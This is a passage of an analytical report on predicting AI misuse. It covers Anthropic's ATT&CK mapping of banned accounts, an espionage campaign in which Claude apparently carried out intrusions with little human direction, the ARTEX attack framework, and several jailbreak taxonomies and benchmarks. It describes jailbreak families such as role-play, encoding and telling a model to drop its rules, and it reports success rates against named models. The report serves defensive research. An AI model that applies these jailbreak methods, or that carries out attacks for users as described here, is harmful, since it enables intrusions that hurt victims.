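The accounts average 16.7 observations each, close to the median of 16 distinct techniques that Guru and colleagues report, so each technique is probably counted once per account, however often the user asked for it. The threat reports used to build the Technique Inference Engine average only seven labels, perhaps partly because most reports describe one attack, while an account can cover several projects. Two techniques in the same account may come from different attacks, as in ATT&CK's group profiles.

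In CISA's tables for the GeoServer break-in, a technique label means that the attackers used that technique on the victim's systems. In Anthropic's data, a label often means only that a user asked the model for help with the technique, and someone who asks for password-stealing malware may never run it.

One request can also produce several labels. The most common techniques were Develop Capabilities (69% of accounts, nearly all of them for writing malware), Obfuscated Files or Information (65%), Data from Local System (56%) and Impair Defenses (55%). A user could get all four labels by asking for one program that collects files, hides from antivirus software and switches it off. The high figures for stealing data and disabling defences may therefore mostly reflect features of the malware people were writing.

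Defense Evasion was the most common tactic, appearing in 84% of accounts. MITRE had split this tactic five weeks before the study came out, so anyone who adds a third half-year of data will first have to convert the labels.

### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100. The score adds three signals: the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Risk formulas more often multiply such factors, on the reasoning that an attack fails if any of them is missing. The invented cases below compare the two methods, using signals that run from 0 to 1 and have equal weight.

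| | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 50 | 0 |
| A criminal builds working malware, with no known victim | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| A user is middling in every respect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 12.5 |

The first two cases follow examples that Guru and colleagues give for choosing addition. A provider would want to know about both, and multiplication would hide them. The drawback, which Guru and colleagues acknowledge, is that the score does not estimate whether an attack will succeed. Very different people, such as the novice and the middling user in the table, can also get the same total.

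### What changed between the half-years

The leading techniques and their frequencies barely changed from one half-year to the next, and the median account used 16 techniques in both. Repeating the first half's ranking would have predicted the common techniques well, just as last year's ranking does for ordinary intrusions. But Anthropic would have learned little from that forecast, since predicting malware development for every account would have been right two times out of three.

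Most users wanted help before an attack rather than during one. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, or going from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Privilege escalation, lateral movement, exfiltration and impact (damaging systems or data) together made up 8.7% of observations. Attacks on cloud infrastructure and on Kerberos, the system that handles logins on many Windows networks, were also less common than in real intrusions.

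In the second half, use shifted somewhat towards work inside compromised networks. Guru and colleagues report that Account Discovery rose by 8.9% and Automated Exfiltration by 6.2%, while Develop Capabilities fell by 12% and Phishing by 8.6%. They do not specify whether these are relative changes or percentage points. Their wording suggests relative changes, since they describe an "8.9% increase" in occurrences but use "percentage points" for the change in risk. They also do not say whether they adjusted for the number of accounts in each half.

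The reading makes a large difference for rare techniques. Suppose each half had 416 accounts. All exfiltration techniques together had about 390 observations, so suppose that Automated Exfiltration appeared in 194 accounts:

| | If the change is relative | If it is in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Develop Capabilities, down 12% | 305 accounts, then 269 | 312 accounts, then 262 |
| Automated Exfiltration, up 6.2% | 94 accounts, then 100 | 84 accounts, then 110 |

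On either reading, the fall in Develop Capabilities is larger than chance would usually produce. For Automated Exfiltration, the relative reading leaves six extra accounts, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence that users asked for less help building tools is therefore stronger than the evidence that they automated more theft.

The change in risk is much larger. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose 22.6 percentage points, from 33.5% in the first half to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues link the rise to low- and mid-skilled users who had begun to use models in live operations, and to specialists building exploits and remote-control software. They say the growth was concentrated in activities such as lateral movement, extracting stored passwords and using web shells.

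Lateral movement alone cannot explain the rise. Even if all 54 accounts that used it were in the second half, they would make up only 13% of that half's accounts, assuming the halves are equal in size. The overall technique profile hardly changed, so something else probably raised many of the scores.

One possible explanation is that the model became more capable. The score counts the model's contribution, so an account's score can rise even if the user asks for the same things. The danger would then be greater, but the higher score would not mean that users had changed their behaviour.

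Another is the boundary between low and medium risk, which apparently lies near the middle of the distribution, so a modest rise in scores could move many accounts across it. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), raising the average by about six points would be enough.

Detection may also have changed, as Guru and colleagues concede. The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail to map them. If the mix of users had stayed the same, the process of finding and choosing accounts would have had to favor riskier accounts over low-risk ones about 2.5 times as strongly as before. The process probably did not change enough to explain the whole rise, but new classifiers aimed at serious misuse could account for part of it.

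### Whether techniques predict risk

Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk user. Five other behaviours, including remote logins, password extraction and web shells, were three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts than among all accounts.

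These results may be partly circular. The study says lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells carry "the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If that means the formula gives extra points for these techniques, the formula itself produces the correlation. If it means that accounts using these techniques happened to score high on the three signals, the finding is more informative. Even then, some circularity may remain, because an analyst who sees lateral movement in an account will presumably rate its potential impact as high.

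Guru and colleagues tested for circularity in a different part of the score, the users' technical skill. Skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), and removing it hardly changed the ranking of accounts (rank correlation 0.96). Skill therefore does not drive the score. Repeating the test with the technique weights removed would help to settle whether the techniques do.

A better test would use an outcome that is not part of the score. Investigators could take the accounts from the first half-year and, without seeing their scores, check whether victims or police later connected each one to a break-in. If lateral movement distinguished the connected accounts from the rest, it would predict harm and not just Anthropic's rating of it.

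A provider that relied on lateral movement as a signal would still miss most of the accounts that Anthropic considers risky. Between 279 and 467 of the 832 accounts were at medium risk or above, depending on how the accounts divide between the halves. Lateral movement appears in 54 accounts, so it would identify at most 19% of the risky accounts. The data also contain no legitimate users, so they can't show how often professional testers ask for help with lateral movement too.

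The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk, with a correlation of 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The way accounts were selected may have weakened the correlation. Accounts with only two or three recorded techniques were presumably less likely to have enough detail for inclusion, and if many of those were low-risk, excluding them would make the number of techniques look less informative than it is.

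All of these data come from one provider. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with an AI agent, so the profile may reflect how people use that product. It leaves out attackers who used another company's model, ran one on their own computers, or went undetected.

### The espionage campaign with an ordinary profile

The highest-scoring user in the study was GTG-1002, with the maximum score of 100. GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the operator of an espionage campaign that it made public in November 2025 and describes as state-sponsored. The operator broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. GTG-1002's ATT&CK profile has 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles, and several low-risk accounts had more than 30 techniques.

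The operator ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools, and connected it to other tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to call other software. Claude could then run a scan, read the result, choose the next step and carry it out. It exploited flaws, stole credentials and selected which data to take, while people intervened at a few key moments. This setup is an example of orchestration, in which software around a model lets it carry out many stages of an attack with little human direction.

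ATT&CK had no ID for any of that. The profile records SSH logins, the exploitation of remote services and the archiving of stolen data, all of which a person could have done by hand. The team extracted behaviour in order to match it to ATT&CK, so anything without an entry could not become an observation. The fact that all 13,873 of the study's observations matched an entry is therefore no evidence that the matrix was complete.

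Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration explains why GTG-1002 was so dangerous. The score is weak support for this, because a state-sponsored operator who has broken into governments would rate highly on threat profile and impact even if a person had typed every command. The description of the campaign is better evidence, since it shows one agent doing work that would otherwise have taken a team. Measuring how much orchestration added would require comparing the campaign with manual attacks by equally capable groups.

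A new ID would also fit awkwardly into the matrix, because orchestration connects the tactics instead of serving one of them. Guru and colleagues therefore propose new categories that cut across the tactics, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. Victims would find such labels hard to apply, because a command looks the same in a log whether a person or an agent issued it. Speed and repetition are clues that an agent was involved, but the model's provider has much better evidence.

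### What the 2024 list got right

Microsoft and OpenAI reported on state-backed groups using language models in February 2024, well before the Anthropic study. Microsoft also proposed adding nine categories of AI-assisted techniques to the shared vocabulary. The list combined uses the companies had seen with others they thought possible, so it was only partly a forecast.

Later reports allow a rough comparison. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that attackers used AI to speed up reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development in late 2025. The May edition added initial access and the exploitation of vulnerabilities to these uses.

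| Use proposed in February 2024 | Later evidence of similar use | New ATT&CK entry, versions 19 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Google Threat Intelligence Group, late 2025 | Query Public AI Services |
| Writing scripts | Guru and colleagues: custom attack scripts | none |
| Developing tools and malware | Guru and colleagues: malware in 67% of accounts | none |
| Social engineering | Google Threat Intelligence Group, late 2025 | Generate Content |
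| Vulnerability research | Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | none |
| Crafting payloads | Guru and colleagues: code to inject into other programs | none |
| Evading anomaly detection | Guru and colleagues: obfuscation in 65% of accounts, a loose match | none |
| Bypassing security features | Guru and colleagues: impairing defences in 55% of accounts, a loose match | none |
| Developing resources and planning | Guru and colleagues: developing capabilities in 69% of accounts | Generate Content, in part |

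All nine categories on the 2024 list turned up in some form, but a simpler list would have done as well. A forecaster in 2024 could have written "AI-assisted" in front of each of ATT&CK's 14 tactics, and by March 2026 all 14 had occurred in Anthropic's data. Categories this broad are almost certain to come true, and they don't help predict which uses would be common. The 2024 list also has no category for a model that carries out an attack itself, since in all nine the model helps a person who does the rest.

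The blanks in the last column are mostly deliberate. ATT&CK's editors classify what an attacker does, regardless of the tool. In the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's changelog for version 19, Generate Content excludes malicious code, which belongs under Develop Capabilities, and covers content whether it is written by hand, bought or produced with AI. This keeps the matrix small, but a count of Generate Content or of malware development doesn't measure how much of the work AI did.

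### How long ATT&CK took to add AI techniques

ATT&CK added an entry for querying public AI services 26 months after Microsoft's post. According to their citation, the editors retrieved the post on 11 March 2024, within four weeks of its publication. ATT&CK already had an entry for obtaining AI tools, but the editors took two years to decide to give this particular use its own ID.

Version 20 of ATT&CK, in October 2026, added Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699), according to *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* (Rees), an unofficial guide. The version 19 changelog had already cited a January 2025 article about prompt injections hidden in invisible text, so the techniques were added at least 20 months after that article. A Japanese news report, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), also lists the removal of data through AI agents and the theft of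 app-specific passwords among the additions.

Rees counts nine additions in all. The others appear to be a technique for evading anti-automation measures, its two sub-techniques, and one new sub-technique each for staging capabilities and disabling tools. None seems to cover orchestration, almost a year after Anthropic described the GTG-1002 campaign.

MITRE can record a specific operation more quickly. It added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to version 20 as a campaign. This appears to be the breach described in Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, in which an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of intrusions between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security recovered the evidence in late February, so MITRE added the entry less than eight months later.

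Analysts can note in the campaign's description that a model did much of the work, but if there is no ID for this, a predictor will treat the campaign like any other intrusion with the same techniques.

These delays make the matrix a poor test of forecasts. A prediction made in June 2026 that attackers would use more orchestration would still be unconfirmed if the proof had to be an ATT&CK entry.

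### Whether the forecast about orchestration came true

Guru and colleagues forecast that attacks would become far more autonomous and that the software around the model would come to separate the most dangerous attackers from the rest. They gave no numbers or dates.

The first part looks right so far. In September 2026, Google described an attacker who built a team of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions, and stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the agents fixed problems and changed internet addresses without an operator.

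At the end of October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) reported that several attackers had used ready-made agentic frameworks and called this a new paradigm of intrusions at machine speed. Only a month earlier, the group had written that the more advanced attackers were beginning to move from simple prompts to agents.

ARTEX, the best known of these frameworks, is a free program for authorised security testing. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and a set of agents turns it into commands. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates its release to July 2026, the month after Anthropic's forecast, and its first known criminal use to August at the latest. Some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Attackers using ARTEX exposed the data of about 67,000 people in South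 Korea. They also gained access, through a backup service, to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The developer withdrew the program on 8 October, but copies remain in circulation. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed on the internet.

One operator can now run many attacks at once. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises a report by the security company CrowdStrike on a Chinese group that directed ARTEX agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. These attacks need much less human labour, but a person still steered the agents, as in the GTG-1002 campaign.

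The techniques remained familiar. FBI analysts mapped ARTEX's activity to existing ATT&CK entries, such as Exploit Public-Facing Application and Web Shell. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, likewise found autonomous agents using standard tools, though the agents left distinctive traces. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research from the summer also found AI adding speed and scale without replacing the methods defenders already knew.

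Anthropic's technique frequencies would still have been a poor guide to the ARTEX attacks. Kerberos attacks and manipulation of cloud infrastructure were uncommon in its data, but both are prominent in the FBI's table. ARTEX users also mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, because they are cheap and rarely refuse requests framed as security testing. Anthropic would therefore have seen little of this activity, however well it monitored its own accounts.

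Orchestration matters to a defender mainly because it leaves less time to respond. In the earlier formula for the expected gap, *p* may stay about the same for each technique while *d* loses some of its value. An alert that an analyst reads after four hours does little good if the intruder finished in three hours. Even a perfect ranking of techniques would not show this change.

The second part of the forecast is more doubtful. When GTG-1002's operator built a system around Claude Code in 2025, that showed unusual ability. A year later, anyone could download a similar system. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that such frameworks lower the skill attackers need, and Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes ARTEX and a similar program, CyberStrikeAI, as key tools in attackers' operations. Guru and colleagues had predicted that lateral movement would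 stop identifying the riskiest users once everyone could do it with AI. The same reasoning applies to orchestration, which may already be a less useful marker.

The later reports also do not show how common these attacks are. Several describe the same framework, security companies have a commercial interest in new threats, and none of the figures gives orchestrated attacks as a share of all intrusions. The reports do show that orchestration spread quickly after June 2026, from a few known cases to many attackers.

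Anthropic's investigators anticipated the change because they had studied how one attacker, GTG-1002, worked, in detail that the matrix could not record. By technique counts, GTG-1002 was unremarkable among the 832 accounts, and the safest prediction from those counts alone was that the same pattern would continue for the next six months.

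## Matrices of attacks on AI systems and of jailbreaks

ATT&CK's editors have been slow to add AI, but other catalogues focus on AI systems. MITRE's ATLAS covers attacks on systems that contain a model, and several research teams have published taxonomies of jailbreaks. These catalogues resemble ATT&CK, but much of their evidence comes from researchers showing that an attack works rather than from cases where someone used one to do harm.

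### What ATLAS contains

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) arranges techniques and sub-techniques under tactics, as ATT&CK does. Its case studies each describe an attack and list the techniques involved. In October 2021, 14 of its 16 tactics came from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). The two specific to AI are AI Model Access, which means gaining some way to use the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as building a copy of the model to practise on.

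| Version | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| Early 2026 (5.4.0) | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| 27 May 2026 | 101 | – | – |

The first two rows are from MITRE's release notes. The other two are from unofficial pages: *MITRE ATLAS*, a summary of version 5.4.0, and *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived extract of MITRE's data file.

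MITRE added 36 techniques to ATLAS in the four years to September 2025 and another 35 in the next eight months. The much larger ATT&CK gained only five between its April and October 2026 versions. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now releases a new version of ATLAS every month, so the May count is probably out of date.

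The first three rows each have exactly one case study for every two techniques, so the number of case studies has grown no faster than the number of techniques. A count of which techniques occur together would draw on only a few dozen cases, whereas the Technique Inference Engine was trained on 6,236 reports.

### Three levels of evidence

In September 2025, MITRE began to label each ATLAS technique by the strength of the evidence for it. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Like ATLAS, ATT&CK includes some techniques that nobody has reported in use, but ATLAS users can filter such techniques out.

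The same release shows how the matrix can list techniques before they appear in incidents. MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques but only one case study. Most of the 15 involve AI agents, such as poisoning an agent's memory or using its tools to send data out.

A predictor trained on demonstrations would partly learn the habits of researchers. Researchers look for unpublished methods, while attackers can keep using an old one for as long as it works. A researcher can also stop once she has shown that an attack works, so demonstrations probably under-represent what attackers do after getting in. If a collection had ten demonstrations of copying a model through its public interface and two real thefts by prompt injection, a popularity baseline would rank copying first, although only prompt injection had caused harm.

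An entry marked "feasible" is a kind of new-technique forecast, because it describes something attackers could do but are not yet known to have done. To rely on these forecasts, a defender needs to know how often they come true, which can be measured by checking which techniques in the September 2025 data have since moved up to "realized". If 50 techniques were marked "feasible" or "demonstrated" then and five became "realized" within a year, the rate would be 10%. The comparison could also show whether "demonstrated" techniques become "realized" more often than "feasible" ones. But a technique becomes "realized" only if somebody reports an incident, and a single incident is enough, so a "realized" technique may still be rare.

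### What NIST's draft adds for agents

NIST, the US standards agency, published its own draft taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), on 9 November 2026. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A tactic in ATLAS covers only the goal. Capabilities and knowledge help to rule out attacks. For example, an attacker who can only email a company's AI assistant cannot alter its training data, but can hide instructions in an email.

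The draft concentrates on AI agents. It has a new index of attacks on them and an index of attacks in general, so that other documents can refer to a particular attack precisely. According to NIST (2026), the draft draws on a literature review, conversations with experts and the agency's own research. It can therefore help a defender list the possible attacks on an agent, but not estimate how often each will occur. The categories may still change, because NIST is accepting comments until 18 December. NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI", and calls AI agents "agentic SI systems".

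### The MLCommons rules for labelling a jailbreak

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published a taxonomy of jailbreaks in February 2026. It covers attacks that consist of a single message. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, divide them into four families:

- Perturbation changes the wording or spelling of a request but keeps its meaning.
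- Encoding Abuse hides the request in another representation or format.
- Overt Carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules or to play a role that has none.
- Composition & Ordering relies on how the parts of the message are arranged.

The families contain eight categories, divided into 17 leaves, the most specific labels. Annotators classify a message by how it tries to get past the safeguards, regardless of what harm the user wants to do. Each split in the tree uses a single criterion, and each message goes in exactly one leaf, based on its dominant mechanism. The taxonomy does not cover messages that combine several mechanisms with none clearly dominant.

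When an attack fits no branch, the team first tries to sharpen the definitions. If that fails, it states what is new about the attack, looks for others that use the same trick, and tests a new branch by reclassifying the whole collection. The team keeps the new branch only if it helps to explain the attacks. Existing branches must keep their meaning so that old labels stay valid. This rule would have prevented the break in the data that ATT&CK's users faced when MITRE split Defense Evasion.

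These rules suit a benchmark because, if each attack has one label, testers can calculate a success rate for each category without counting any attack twice. MLCommons (2026) complains that organisations test models against different informal collections of attacks and then cannot justify their claims of coverage to auditors.

For prediction, the one-leaf rule discards useful data. If a message gives the model a role to play and also encodes the request, the label records only one of these techniques, so nobody can later count how often they occur together. It may also be unclear which one dominates, since the encoding might be essential against one model and unnecessary against another. The only way to find out is to remove each part and try again. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) instead puts combinations in a separate class of "mixed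 attacks", but that label alone does not show which techniques the attacker combined. Prediction requires every label that applies, as in ATT&CK.

In October 2026 MLCommons released a benchmark based on the taxonomy. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight models that anyone can download, first plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreak methods. The methods are secret, so that developers cannot train their models against them. Rewriting the requests raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. The most effective methods used role-play and templates, or wrapped the request in a structured format. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the rewritten requests than to the plain ones, perhaps because they recognised the jailbreak or could not understand it.

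The comparison between categories is unreliable because the automated judge made many errors. Checked against human ratings, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it had flagged safe answers that often in the main test, the overall rate could not have been as low as the reported 18.7%. Its error rates there must therefore have been different, and they may have varied between categories. The benchmark also used only 12 methods, so at least five of the 17 leaves went untested, and the team excluded one of the 12 from the results.

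### Jailbreak attempts by 48 students

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) studied how people attack a model when they choose their own methods. They gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included getting the model to make biased statements, give harmful information and reveal a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with about three attacking messages each. The attacks succeeded in 185 conversations (14%). The researchers sorted the techniques into seven families and gave each conversation as many labels as applied.

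| | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
| Overloading or distracting the model | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Planting false or harmful context in the conversation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |
| Claiming special privileges | 100 | 11.0% |
| Ready-made triggers from earlier research | 51 | 23.5% |
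| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

The counts for the seven families add up to 2,296 labels, or about 1.8 for each conversation that used any technique. This average understates how often students combined techniques, because two techniques from the same family count once. Giarrusso and colleagues report that most conversations had several labels. The technique students most often used alone was presenting the request as harmless, for example as academic research, but they did so in only 51 conversations and combined it with other techniques in 240.

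Whether combining techniques helped is less clear. The most effective pair, which mixed a legitimate goal with a harmful one and dictated how the answer should begin, worked in 6 of 20 conversations (30%). But dictating the beginning worked 31% of the time across all the combinations that included it, so mixing the goals added no measurable benefit.

The students attacked one small model in a single session, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on leading models. How often they combined techniques probably generalizes better, though people with more time or experience may work differently.

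A provider with millions of conversations would need to automate the labelling. Giarrusso and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 91 of the successful jailbreak conversations. On average, it identified only 22% of the family labels without the taxonomy and 26% with it. It detected that a jailbreak was under way in 66% of the conversations without the taxonomy and 78% with it. Newer models may do better at both tasks.

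### Single methods and composites

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) treat combinations of attack methods as the normal case. They call a single method a primitive and a combination of two or more a composite. They collected 67 primitives with four roles. The 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, for example by placing it in a fictional document. The 21 augmentations support the request, for example with an appeal to authority. The 17 transformations change its form, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image. The six follow-ups are fixed messages sent after the model's first answer.

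Combining one core strategy with any selection of augmentations and at most one transformation gives 23 × 2²¹ × 18, or about 870 million, combinations. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million after excluding those whose parts cannot work together. In July 2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts chose on four models, using requests about cyberattacks and four kinds of weapons. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of these five areas.

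| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The experts did better mainly because they concentrated on a few effective primitives. They mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search. Across the ten combinations of the two vulnerable models and five areas, the success rates of the two approaches had a rank correlation of 0.93.

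Knowing the parts therefore helps predict which combinations will work on a vulnerable model, but not necessarily which ones attackers will choose. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adjust an attack to the model's answers, so their results do not cover attackers who adapt.

### Whether new jailbreaks reuse known parts

If new jailbreaks mostly recombine known parts, a provider can prepare for many of them before they appear. Timm and colleagues offer some support for this. They expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because providers patch them, but say the underlying mechanism still works in a new form. However, they built almost every attack from published ideas, so their tests could not measure how often attackers invent new ones.

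Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, studied a much larger collection. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers published since 2023. Merging duplicates reduced 6,366 mentions to 2,521 distinct attacks, which they sorted into a taxonomy with 507 leaves. They estimate that about 18% of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy, down from 27% in late 2023, so the rest would be variations on known types.

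But the 18% appears to be a share of mentions, including repeated mentions of the same attack. Iyer and colleagues count 1,133 attacks as novel, which is 18% of the mentions but 45% of the distinct attacks.

The leaves give a better estimate of how many attacks were new in kind. Only 401 leaves contain any attacks, and each can have only one first attack. So at most 401 of the 2,521 attacks (16%) started a new leaf, and the rest were added to existing ones.

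This supports the claim that new attacks resemble old ones, but the result depends on how broad the leaves are. Sixty leaves are catch-alls that each hold at least ten different techniques, and one, for subtle alterations to images, holds 126. Almost any new attack that alters an image would fit there, however original. Each attack is also assigned to only one leaf, so we cannot tell from the data whether it combined several known methods or modified one.

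Most new jailbreaks probably reuse known parts, since the students combined techniques in most conversations and most published attacks fit a type that already had examples. But if the parts are defined broadly enough, any jailbreak can be said to reuse them. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) already noted that attacks often combine techniques, and called it impossible to list every technique.

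### A list of tests is not a forecast

Suppose the claim holds and a taxonomy has 50 parts. Ignoring order, they form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. A provider could afford to test every pair and triple. Timm and colleagues estimate that random search costs about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Multiplying these figures by the number of jailbreaks found gives the total search cost, which suggests a cost of at most about $5 per combination. At that price, testing one version of every pair would cost around $6,000, and every triple around $100,000.

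However, the same list is nearly useless as a forecast. Its 1,225 pairs cover every new jailbreak that combines two of the parts, but the list doesn't show which pair will come next. If the provider picked 20 pairs at random, they would have a 1.6% chance of including the next new pair. To do better, the provider would need data on which parts attackers combine, which the one-leaf rule discards.

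A taxonomy can also show what existing tests leave out. Iyer and colleagues arranged attacks in a grid of four targets by six kinds of technique and found that three major benchmarks covered at most six of the 24 cells. None of the six benchmarks they examined tested attacks that disrupt a service, for example by making the model do a lot of needless computation.

An empty cell may reflect only how the attacks were sorted. The grid has no entries for stealing information through instructions hidden in outside material, which Iyer and colleagues mark as a gap in the literature. But two of the benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test this attack. Each leaf could go in only one cell, and most leaves involving hidden instructions were placed under hijacking the system's tools.

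### Labels fitted afterwards

A label is evidence of foresight only if someone could have assigned it before the attack appeared. The published taxonomies don't show that anyone could have, because their makers fitted them to attacks they had already collected. The MLCommons team kept revising its tree until every attack in its collection had a leaf. Giarrusso and colleagues refined their families using the same conversations they then labelled. Successfully classifying those attacks was therefore not a forecast, and neither were the clusters that Al-Shaer and colleagues found in ATT&CK profiles, since they built the clusters from those same profiles.

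A fair test would freeze a taxonomy and apply it to every jailbreak published afterwards. Annotators would give each attack one label, several, or none if nothing fits. The MLCommons taxonomy is a good candidate, because the October benchmark used the February version unchanged. The benchmark itself was not such a test, because Maple and colleagues chose attacks to represent each category.

To show that combinations of a matrix's parts were predictable, someone would have to rank them before the new jailbreaks appeared and compare the ranking with a simple baseline, such as pairing the most common parts. Even if every later attack fitted the matrix, that would show only that the parts were known.

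The 106 leaves that Iyer and colleagues left empty are the closest thing to advance labels. No paper in the collection mentioned these attacks, which include hiding instructions in a meeting invitation. Iyer and colleagues added them because other security literature describes them or because they seemed possible. Later papers will show how many of these attacks researchers go on to study. Like a "feasible" entry in ATLAS, though, a new paper about one of them would not show that attackers use the technique.

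### How jailbreak labels differ from ATT&CK techniques

People can label jailbreaks about as consistently as they label ATT&CK techniques. Iyer and colleagues had two people classify the same 115 attacks, and the pair's agreement had a kappa of 0.70, close to the 0.68 that Ryan and colleagues found for ATT&CK. The jailbreak and ATT&CK labels differ more in what they describe.

Unlike an intrusion, a single message has no stages. The roles in the AI Security Leaderboard restrict which parts can be combined, much as tactics do, but only the follow-ups have to come after the other parts. Longer conversations have an order. Some students, for example, began with innocent questions and gradually made them more harmful. But Giarrusso and colleagues labelled whole conversations, so the labels do not record which technique came first.

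Predicting missing techniques is also of little use here. An intrusion leaves only partial traces, but a model's provider normally has the whole conversation. It therefore does not need to infer unseen parts of a jailbreak, though it may still have trouble recognising the techniques used. The provider does not know what the user did with the answer or what the next user will try.

Public jailbreak data also lack anything like ATT&CK's groups. Iyer and colleagues counted attacks in papers, which are not written by the people misusing models. Jailbreaks circulate in forums, so two users who send the same text may have nothing in common except where they found it. Comparing an attacker with known groups, as Kuwano and colleagues did, would require records of the same people over time.

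Names for jailbreaks are also less stable. MITRE sometimes changes ATT&CK's numbers but publishes the changes, whereas jailbreak researchers have no common numbering. GCG, a method that searches automatically for text that makes a model comply, appears under 29 names in 376 of the papers that Iyer and colleagues collected. Taxonomies also disagree about how to group attacks. MLCommons classifies rewording a request while keeping its meaning as Perturbation, separate from encoding, but Giarrusso and colleagues put rewording and encoding in one family. Frequencies from one taxonomy therefore can't be used in the other without relabelling the attacks.

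AI providers could fill some of these gaps from their own records. They can see which accounts return and what a user tries after a refusal, so they could treat each attempt as a step and predict the next one. If many users who fail with a plain request try role-play next and encoding after that, the sequence would be useful for prediction even though no single message has stages. Providers would have to label each attempt separately, keep all the labels that apply, and compare the predictions with a baseline that always predicts the most common next attempt.

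## What can be inferred from few public incidents

Anyone outside the AI companies who wants to predict misuse has to work from published incidents, and there are few of them. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) listed 68 case studies in its July release, up from 57 in the spring. Only 18 of the 68 are incidents, and the other 50 are exercises in which researchers attacked a system to find out whether they could.

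### What the 18 incidents are

| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Attackers planted malicious code, models or tools for AI developers and users to install | 4 |
| Attackers fooled or corrupted a detector or chatbot, or tried to | 4 |
| Fraudsters got past an identity check based on face recognition | 3 |
| Outsiders got into AI infrastructure or cloud accounts | 3 |
| Attackers used a generative model or its online service for a harmful purpose | 3 |
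| Companies copied a rival's model by training on its answers | 1 |

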